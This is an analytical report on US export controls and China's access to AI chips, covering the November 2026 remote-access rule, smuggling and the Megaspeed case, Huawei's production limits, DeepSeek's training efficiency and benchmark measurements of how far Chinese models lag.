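Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it wasn't allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

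BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that exception. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that it knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Recommender systems, such as those that suggest videos or products, are exempt.

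The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports.

BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later, although *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reported that it took effect immediately. The rule covers data centres that serve customers headquartered in embargoed countries, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering data centres located in those countries. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop serving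 them. The public can comment until 19 January.

A "significant volume" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 758 H100s. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, so a lab renting just under the limit could repeat that run in

$$\frac{2{,}790{,}000}{758 \times 24} \approx 153 \text{ days}.$$

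Training a 2026 frontier model that way would take far too long. The limit applies to the combined total across data centres that are linked and work as one, but a lab could apparently rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. That would be enough for separate experiments or for serving users, but not for one very large training run.

The rule also does not cover chips inside the United States. Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

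### Legal imports and stockpiles

Legal imports and Chinese-made chips together came to roughly 1.2 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. This range follows from two ratios in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compares smuggled chips with China's other sources. The split between imported and Chinese-made chips is less clear.

Revenue can be a misleading measure of how much computing power China imports. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the US government stopped the sales. At around $12,000 each, that is about 380,000 chips, but they have the computing power of only 57,000 H100s.

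Stockpiles are mostly chips that companies bought legally before a rule took effect, so they shouldn't be counted again. DeepSeek's parent company, for example, bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. Such a stockpile loses importance quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that pace, after two years a stockpile's share of the total would fall to a ninth of what it was.

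The January 2026 rule could have greatly increased legal imports. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the possible volume between 700,000 H200s, the number Nvidia then had in stock, and a cap of about 900,000. But in late February, Nvidia said Washington had approved small amounts, and that the company had earned nothing from them yet and didn't know whether Beijing would let the chips in. In November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that China was running short of both Nvidia computing power to rent abroad and permitted Nvidia cards to buy.

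### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. The lower end is based on chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing. In the worked example earlier in this report, a follower that lost a third of its chips would fall about 1.7 months further behind.

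Older evidence came from sellers. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though sellers can exaggerate and may list the same goods twice. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* reports that the Financial Times used contracts and company documents to trace $1 billion of Nvidia chips sold in China in the three months after the controls tightened in 2025. Black-market sellers sold B200s as well as older models.

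China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues find that China's figure for server imports from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for server exports to China.

Legal trade can also explain part of these gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. An ordinary office server shipped from Taiwan to China through another country would therefore create the same mismatch as a smuggled AI server.

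The prices are stronger evidence that the shipments contain advanced chips. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian data cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical of machines with eight advanced AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If a server costs $400,000 and holds eight B200s, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, or 500,000 H100-equivalents. The true number could be lower if the average includes some legal servers, or higher because smugglers don't always declare what they ship.

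SemiAnalysis also says restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power at 1.9 gigawatts, or 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. This is about twice Epoch AI's median, but it includes most of 2026. SemiAnalysis keeps much of its data for paying subscribers. It believes the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States itself. If so, the new licences for five other countries will miss a lot of the smuggling.

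### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. These rentals were legal until November 2026. The authorities suspect that Megaspeed also diverted chips to China, which would have been illegal.

ABC News gives the timeline from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore's police inspected the company and interviewed its former leader, the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

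The reported amounts vary. Johnson mentions $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information, a technology news site, links Alice Huang to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. At $50,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server cost, $7 billion would buy 140,000 chips. Until a court or regulator publishes an inventory, nobody outside the investigation can tell how many of Megaspeed's chips stayed in Malaysia.

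The case had large political effects. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, but was back in the job by early December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. The remote access rule came out days later. BIS (2026), which is part of Commerce, noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

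### Renting chips abroad

Remote access is the least certain part of China's supply. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and subtracting what American labs have reserved leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent. Chinese companies can't be using nearly all of that, because cloud providers have many other customers, so the upper figure is only a ceiling.

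Before the rule, Nvidia had already told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their business must come from customers outside China, according to Downing. After the rule, Nvidia reportedly asked manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and banks suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI (2026).

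SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond to the rule by training models at home and serving users from abroad. The rule targets large blocks of connected chips, so this would make sense if training needs such a block while serving can use small blocks in many places. But it would also increase demand for the chips inside China.

### Chips made in China

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. A CNAS average of several forecasts, cited in the Effective Altruism Forum post, puts Huawei's 2026 output at 390,000 H200-equivalents. The January rule might let in about twice that many H200s. In 2025, the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while some private analysts expected several times more. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, also design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for much of the same factory capacity.

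Domestic output depends on foreign supplies at two points, the first of which is the factory. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, prints circuits with older machines from the Dutch company ASML, because the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. The older machines need several passes to print the finest layers, and every pass can spoil some chips. If a process had 30 extra steps and each ruined 1% of the chips, only 74% would survive. SMIC also uses American and Japanese tools that need spare parts and servicing. Bills in the US Senate would press the Netherlands and Japan to match the American restrictions on this equipment.

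Chinese chip designers also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all of it. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed export controls on this memory, so Chinese designers have had to rely on stockpiles, smuggling and the first output of the Chinese company CXMT.

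Huawei's best widely available chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two processor dies with eight memory stacks. With $d$ dies and $m$ stacks, the number of finished chips can't exceed

$$\min\left(\frac{d}{2},\ \frac{m}{8}\right).$$

In 2025, the Washington think tank CSIS reported that Taiwan's TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for companies secretly buying on Huawei's behalf. Each Huawei 910C uses two dies and eight memory stacks, so those dies would be enough for a million chips. But if Huawei had only five million memory stacks, for example, it could finish just 625,000, no matter how many dies it had. An estimate of Chinese production that counts only processors can therefore be much too high. Chips with TSMC dies are also little evidence that China can replace foreign factories.

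Quality is a further limit. The 910C has about 60% of the H100's performance, and Huawei plans to release a chip close to the H200, the Ascend 960, only at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's. (What this means for the labs' daily work is the subject of the next section.)

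### China and the United States compared

The table below adds up the chips from all routes as of the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The first row uses the midpoint of the range above.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| **Chips in China** | **1.5** | **1.9** | **2.9** |
| Chips rented abroad | 0.67 | unknown | 9 |

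The middle estimate for chips in China is about a tenth of the 20 million sold worldwide. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, about seven times China's total, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone held around 5 million H100-equivalents. But some of these companies' chips are outside the United States, and Chinese customers may rent a few of them, so ownership doesn't show exactly who uses the chips.

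The gap between individual labs is wider. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as the middle estimate for all of China. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, or about 24,500 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had 386,000 at the end of 2024, roughly 16 times as many. DeepSeek has never confirmed the estimate, and ByteDance and Alibaba certainly have far more computing power than DeepSeek. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve around a billion users.

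China will probably fall further behind in total computing power. If in 2026 it received the full 900,000 H200s, Huawei made its 390,000 and smugglers brought in another 500,000, China's stock would roughly double, to about 3.7 million. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that new capacity is still doubling every nine months. The estimate for China leaves out the smaller Chinese chip designers, but the generous H200 figure probably more than makes up for them.

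### Where the estimates could be wrong

Researchers estimate the number of chips mainly by dividing manufacturers' revenue by typical prices. They then assign the chips to owners using company reports, customs records and the electricity capacity of known data centres. Mistakes can be large compared with China's total. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in its handling of Oracle's chips that had added about a million H100-equivalents to the world total, equal to 5% of that total and about half of what China had. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to this dataset only at the end of that month, so earlier comparisons based on it understate China's share.

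Measuring in H100-equivalents also distorts the comparison. An H20 counts as 15% of an H100, although it can serve some models at least as fast. The measure also doesn't account for software problems and slow connections between chips, which make a large cluster of Huawei chips less useful for training than its H100-equivalents suggest. The estimates may therefore be too low for a company that mostly serves users, and are probably too high for a lab training a frontier model on domestic chips.

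### Do controls hold China back or help its chipmakers?

Supporters of export controls point to China's shortage of advanced chips. Chinese companies have paid smugglers, rented chips in Malaysia and used front companies to obtain dies from Taiwan, which they wouldn't do if domestic chips were good enough. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s, one of Nvidia's newest chips, has risen to $2.8 million. In the supporters' view, strong Chinese models don't show that the controls failed, and the remedy would be better enforcement, because smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power in China by Epoch AI's median estimate and Chinese companies rented more abroad.

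That argument explains a lot, but it can become hard to disprove. If people treat weak Chinese models as evidence that the controls work and strong ones as evidence that chips are getting around them, no result could count against the controls. A better test is whether labs with little access to smuggled or rented chips fall further behind than labs with more, but outsiders don't know enough about which labs have which chips to run it.

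Critics, including Jensen Huang, argue that controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Chinese companies that can't count on Nvidia have to buy from Huawei or Cambricon, report bugs and adapt their software. The chipmakers can then invest the revenue in better products. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times that of a year earlier.

Beijing has also discouraged imports of American chips. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws and urged companies to avoid the chip. In September they told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, and they later required new state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. Low imports can therefore reflect Chinese policy as well as American controls. If Washington licensed 900,000 H200s and Beijing let in only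 300,000, Chinese policy would account for the 600,000 that didn't arrive.

Selling more Nvidia chips to China would not necessarily have kept it dependent on them. China set up its national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the chip controls, and would have supported Huawei anyway. When memory or factory capacity limits Huawei's output, Huawei can't make extra chips that year to replace lost Nvidia sales. Those lost sales can only strengthen the case for building more factories, which the controls on chipmaking tools make slower and more expensive.

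Supporters of the controls have the better evidence for now. OpenAI alone added about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025, more than three times what CNAS expected Huawei to make in 2026. The critics may still be right about the 2030s, if CXMT learns to make enough memory and SMIC can do without foreign tools. Beijing evidently thinks that chance is worth a worse chip shortage today, since it has turned away chips its own labs wanted to buy.

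## What developers report about working with fewer chips

A lab that can't get enough chips has to choose which work to give up. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that American labs put a huge amount of their computing power into research on the next generation of models, while serving customers already used up most of Alibaba's. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates the discussion, in which leaders of several Chinese labs talked openly about how far behind they were.

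### Four uses of compute

Developers use compute for experiments, the final pre-training run, reinforcement learning and serving users. A follower can copy something useful for each.

| Use | What a follower can copy | What it still has to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Knowledge of which ideas worked | Tests of whether they work with its own data and chips |
| Final pre-training run | Efficient designs, or a finished open model | The whole run, if it wants a model of its own |
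| Reinforcement learning | The method, public practice tasks, worked examples to start from | Its own model's attempts at every problem |
| Serving users | Ways to use less memory and arithmetic | Every token it generates |

Followers save the most compute on experiments, which use most of the compute that goes into a model. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the total. Suppose a project uses 100 units of compute: 20 for the final run, 20 for reinforcement learning and 60 for experiments. Avoiding half the experiments saves 30 units, while making the final run a third cheaper in compute saves fewer than 7.

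Followers still have to do some of their own testing. Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and discussed the trip with Shao in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*. He said labs there test DeepSeek's new methods and sometimes find that one doesn't improve their own models, because each lab designs its models around its own chips and data.

There is less to copy in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, and in serving, where almost every user's question needs a new answer. One possible exception is Moonshot, which Anthropic says secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude. If that is right, Anthropic's chips did part of Moonshot's serving.

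### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek trained V3, the base of its reasoning model R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in under two months. Its December 2024 technical report describes three main savings.

The first is a design called mixture of experts. Most layers of V3 contain 256 small networks, or experts, and for each token the model picks eight of them, plus one that handles every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any given token. A standard approximation for the number of operations in training is

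$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters used per token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Using all 671 billion parameters every time would have taken 18 times as much. That exaggerates the saving, since an ordinary model could probably match V3 with fewer parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, is a fairer comparison. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text and reported 30.8 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many as V3 took, and V3 did better on most of the tests DeepSeek published.

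DeepSeek also compressed V3's attention memory, the numbers a model stores about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again as it writes. According to a 2025 DeepSeek paper on V3's hardware, this memory takes up about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a 100,000-token conversation, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The saving matters most in serving and reinforcement learning, where a chip can handle more long texts at once.

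The third saving is low-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of V3's calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, which halves the memory the numbers need and roughly doubles the chip's speed. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so if one number in a set is much larger than the rest, the small ones may all round to zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value affects only its own group, and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In tests on smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

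DeepSeek converted the chip-hours into dollars at an assumed rent of $2 per hour.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.58 million** |

The $5.6 million total for V3 leaves out earlier experiments, salaries, data and the price of buying the chips. If the final run used a fifth of the project's compute, all of that compute would have cost about $28 million at the same rental price. If it used a tenth, which is roughly OpenAI's share, the cost would have been $56 million. The $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what a follower would pay to repeat the run once somebody has worked out how to train the model, but it understates the cost of developing V3.

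Other Chinese labs have also pursued efficiency. Chan reports that Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's later "sparse attention", which lets a model consult only part of a long text at each step, and that Moonshot trained one Kimi model to run with 4-bit numbers. Alibaba has also pushed 4-bit versions of Qwen, though some research finds that such low precision makes models worse. American labs are adopting very low precision too, but Chan says efficiency is much more central to Chinese labs' research, largely out of necessity.

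DeepSeek reports that efficiency hasn't made up for the chip shortage. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, it says the model knows less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. V3.2 also tends to need more tokens than Google's Gemini 3 Pro to produce an answer of the same quality, which offsets part of what DeepSeek saves on serving. For example, a model that costs 40% less per token but needs 50% more tokens would cost only 10% less per answer.

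### Reinforcement learning and serving need more chips

Post-training took less than 0.2% of the chip-hours used to train V3. A year later, DeepSeek said V3.2's post-training had used more than 10% as much compute as its pre-training. In July 2026 it updated V4-Flash, the smaller of its two V4 models, by post-training alone. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek said the updated model beat the April preview of the larger V4-Pro on several tests of programming and agent work. As reinforcement learning contributes more to a model's ability, a follower has to develop more of that ability with its own compute.

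Serving a model can take as many chips as training it. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites DeepSeek's February 2025 estimate that R1's API would earn $562,027 on an average day if customers paid the full rate for every token, 545% more than the API cost to run. That puts the cost at about $87,000 a day, enough to rent around 1,800 chips at $2 an hour each. DeepSeek had trained V3 on only slightly more chips and needed them for two months, but serving requires chips continuously.

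Lambert thinks serving now determines which models a lab can build. He told Shao that a Chinese lab could train a model with 2.5 trillion parameters but could barely serve it, because it doesn't have enough of the large Nvidia systems that run such models efficiently. Even if the lab released the weights, few outsiders could run a model that big on their own chips.

A small stock of chips also makes the final training run riskier, because the run takes longer and a lab that discovers a serious mistake near the end loses all that time. A run of 5 million chip-hours takes three weeks on 10,000 chips but 15 weeks on 2,000. One lab told Lambert how long its pre-training run had taken, and he was astonished that it had risked so much time on a single run. American companies try to finish in a few months at most.

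### Training on Huawei chips

Huawei's chips are better suited to serving models than to training them, because they come closest to Nvidia's in memory bandwidth. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 can serve about as many tokens as three Huawei Ascend 950DTs, but can do as much frontier-model training as eight to ten of them.

Training needs more raw arithmetic than running a model does, and the chips have to exchange data constantly. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's network for connecting chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's equivalent. This particularly affects mixture-of-experts models, because they send tokens back and forth between experts on different chips. The older Ascend 910C also can't calculate directly in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for V3, so a lab that trains on it misses some of DeepSeek's savings.

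In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. When DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters later reported that the chips were used for some of the training. But "training" can include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has said that the chips were used for pre-training. Lambert told Shao that he didn't believe DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei chips, and that only tiny models had been trained on them.

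In June 2026, the food delivery company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this plausible. LongCat uses only about 48 billion parameters per token, so the run needed about three times as much compute as V3's, and Meituan's description of the chips' limited memory fits Huawei's older Ascend 910B. He estimates that the final run would have taken about 33 days. Meituan didn't disclose the actual duration or how much time it lost to failures. In outside tests, LongCat performed about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well behind the best models.

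Chinese chips can pre-train a large model, but DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. Huawei reportedly allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of these chips would need 49 days to pre-train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3. At the same efficiency, DeepSeek's 16,000 would need about five months. It makes more sense to use them for serving and for generating the model's attempts in reinforcement learning, because even mediocre domestic chips can speed up a lab's training by freeing its Nvidia chips for pre-training.

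### What the founders say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the most detailed account of the shortage at a four-hour meeting with investors, the minutes of which leaked in July 2026. Neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the minutes when Zhang reported on them in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. But Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek then paused a new funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports of his comments. That suggests the minutes are at least partly genuine.

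In the minutes, Liang attributes every difference between Chinese and American AI, including those in talent and applications, to computing power. He estimates that DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, with about a twentieth of their compute, and hopes to reduce the lag to three to six months. The simple formula used earlier gives a lag of about 12 months for a lab with that share of the leader's compute, so his estimate is at least plausible. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

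Liang also says that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters per token, compared with tens of billions in China, and that DeepSeek couldn't train one even with all the money it had just raised. According to a machine translation quoted in the online discussion *DeepSeek pause fundraise after comments on compute gap to US leaked*, training one would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting research. DeepSeek had raised about $7.4 billion, or $148,000 for each of the 50,000 chips, which is about three times what a B200, a somewhat older Nvidia chip, costs with its share of the server. The main obstacle therefore seems to be supply, or the very high prices buyers pay when they can't get chips legally.

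A founder who is raising money has good reasons to tell this story, because achieving so much with a twentieth of the compute implies that DeepSeek's staff are excellent and that it needs only more chips. But Liang's other answers don't quite fit. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), an unofficial translation of selected questions, he says that the post-training gap comes mainly from high-quality labelled data, and that the limit is time, not money or chips. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. In another answer, however, he says the company can't afford enough of this data. He also says that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips, which may be true of a first attempt but not of testing an idea at full scale.

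At the January conference, Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within three to five years at 20%, and called that very optimistic. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that China's success with open models was misleading and that the gap with America might be widening. These statements deserve some weight because they don't flatter the speakers' companies, especially Zhipu, which had just gone public. But Zhipu had co-hosted the event, and the moderator ended it by calling for more investment in compute, so talk of scarcity wasn't entirely against Zhipu's interests.

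Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, emphasised ingenuity, saying that the company's training method, a version of Muon, gets twice as much learning from each token and that its new attention design runs six to ten times faster on long tasks. Moonshot sells cheap models, so it has a commercial interest in these claims. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more optimistic than Lin. Yao named chip production as a bottleneck, but thought the core issue behind the gap might be whether Chinese researchers would take risks on unproven ideas.

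Lambert heard much the same on his visits. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* reports that a lack of Nvidia chips limited every lab's progress and that the labs would obviously buy more if they could. The labs spoke well of Huawei's chips for running models for users. Company press staff sat in on many of the meetings, so the labs may have told him what they wanted an American audience to hear. But the high prices of smuggled Nvidia chips support their account of a shortage. ChinaTalk reports that Liang said DeepSeek needs Huawei less than its rivals do because it can get some "noncompliant chips", an admission from which a founder has little to gain.

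### Does distillation replace chips?

If large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, as Anthropic says, then export controls also limit distillation. IAPS repeats the point but relies on Anthropic for it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters nearly the opposite, that distillation appeals to labs short of compute because an American model can solve a difficult problem in one expensive query and the Chinese team can then reuse the answer in training.

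The engineer is right about the cost of producing and using the examples. A lab can use a saved answer to train every later model without paying again for the computing that produced it. Training on the answers also takes little computing. V3's pre-training took about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, one pass through the estimated 302 billion tokens that Alibaba allegedly took from Claude would take about 54,000 chip-hours, or 27 hours on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used. Even several passes would take only days.

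Anthropic's argument is stronger for the work before and after that step. The answers are of little use without a good base model, and pre-training V3 took 49 times as many chip-hours as that one pass. A lab can avoid pre-training by downloading an open model, but it still needs chips for reinforcement learning and serving.

Outputs from American models therefore replace compute mainly at the start of post-training, where they spare a weak model thousands of failed attempts. They can also save a lab experiments by showing what a better model would do. After that, a lab with more chips gains more from the same outputs because it can follow them with more reinforcement learning. Chinese labs will need more chips for the same result if American companies cut off their outputs. If the US government cuts off chips, the labs will have more reason to distil but will gain less from each output.

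### Matching one model or matching the total

Lennart Heim, then at the think tank RAND, accepted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) that scarce chips wouldn't stop China from building a competitive model. He compared compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many units or try as many new products. Heim put America's total compute at about ten times China's, and argued that this total matters more than whether a Chinese model matches the best American one on tests.

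Matching one of the leader's models can increase a follower's disadvantage elsewhere. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute, the follower has 1, and each spends 0.3 on similar models. The leader has 9.7 units left for experiments, other models and users, and the follower has 0.7. The leader's tenfold advantage in total compute becomes a nearly fourteenfold advantage in what is left for other work.

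A fast follower can partly make up for having fewer chips overall. It can copy the leader's results instead of running as many experiments, and it can release its weights to reach users without serving them all, though it earns less that way. But copying the leader's model doesn't give it the ability to produce the next one. A lab's total chip supply also increasingly affects the model itself, because reinforcement learning uses more compute and a lab has little reason to build a model it can't afford to serve.

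Lambert expects the gap to grow for a related reason. He told Shao that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have enough paying users to support another tenfold increase in training compute. He thought ByteDance and Alibaba could keep up longer than the start-ups because they used Nvidia chips abroad, but the American rule of November 2026 now threatens that advantage. The start-ups might gain an extra year by pooling their chips, but Lambert doesn't expect them to do it. Liang also complained to investors that China has too many companies building the same kind of model, and predicted that only three or four would remain serious competitors.

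## Measurements of how far followers lag, before and after access closed

Liang Wenfeng guesses that DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind, a longer lag than in nearly every outside measurement. Most outside measurements in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, though one popular index puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 less than two months behind.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

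The longest series uses Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope $\alpha_b$, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability:

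$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Epoch AI combines test scores into a single scale, so it can rate a model that hasn't been run on every test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on this scale and GPT-5 has 150.

By this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Epoch calculates the lag for each day by finding how long ago the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which Chinese labs matched in May 2024, after 14 months. The data end in December 2025.

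Epoch AI also compares open-weight models from any country with closed ones. It estimates that the best open models trailed by an average of about three months from the start of 2023 to October 2025, and by four months from January to May 2026. These lags are shorter than the lag for Chinese models partly because Meta's Llama models count as open.

The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 8 points should correspond to

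$$\frac{8}{14}\times 12 \approx 6.9 \text{ months}.$$

The direct measurement is shorter mainly because its rule is lenient. Epoch AI recalculates the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag becomes six months. Four months is therefore close to the shortest lag consistent with the data, and six or seven is a better estimate.

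### Harder and private tests

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models when it came out in April. V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as models that were two months old.

CAISI also uses a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4, so its odds are about 14 times as high. At a difficulty where V4 solves half the tasks, GPT-5.5 would solve 93%.

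The next table shows how much the choice of test matters. The GLM-5.2 scores come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Yes | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Yes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
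| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 79% | 46% | No result |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 44% | 42% |

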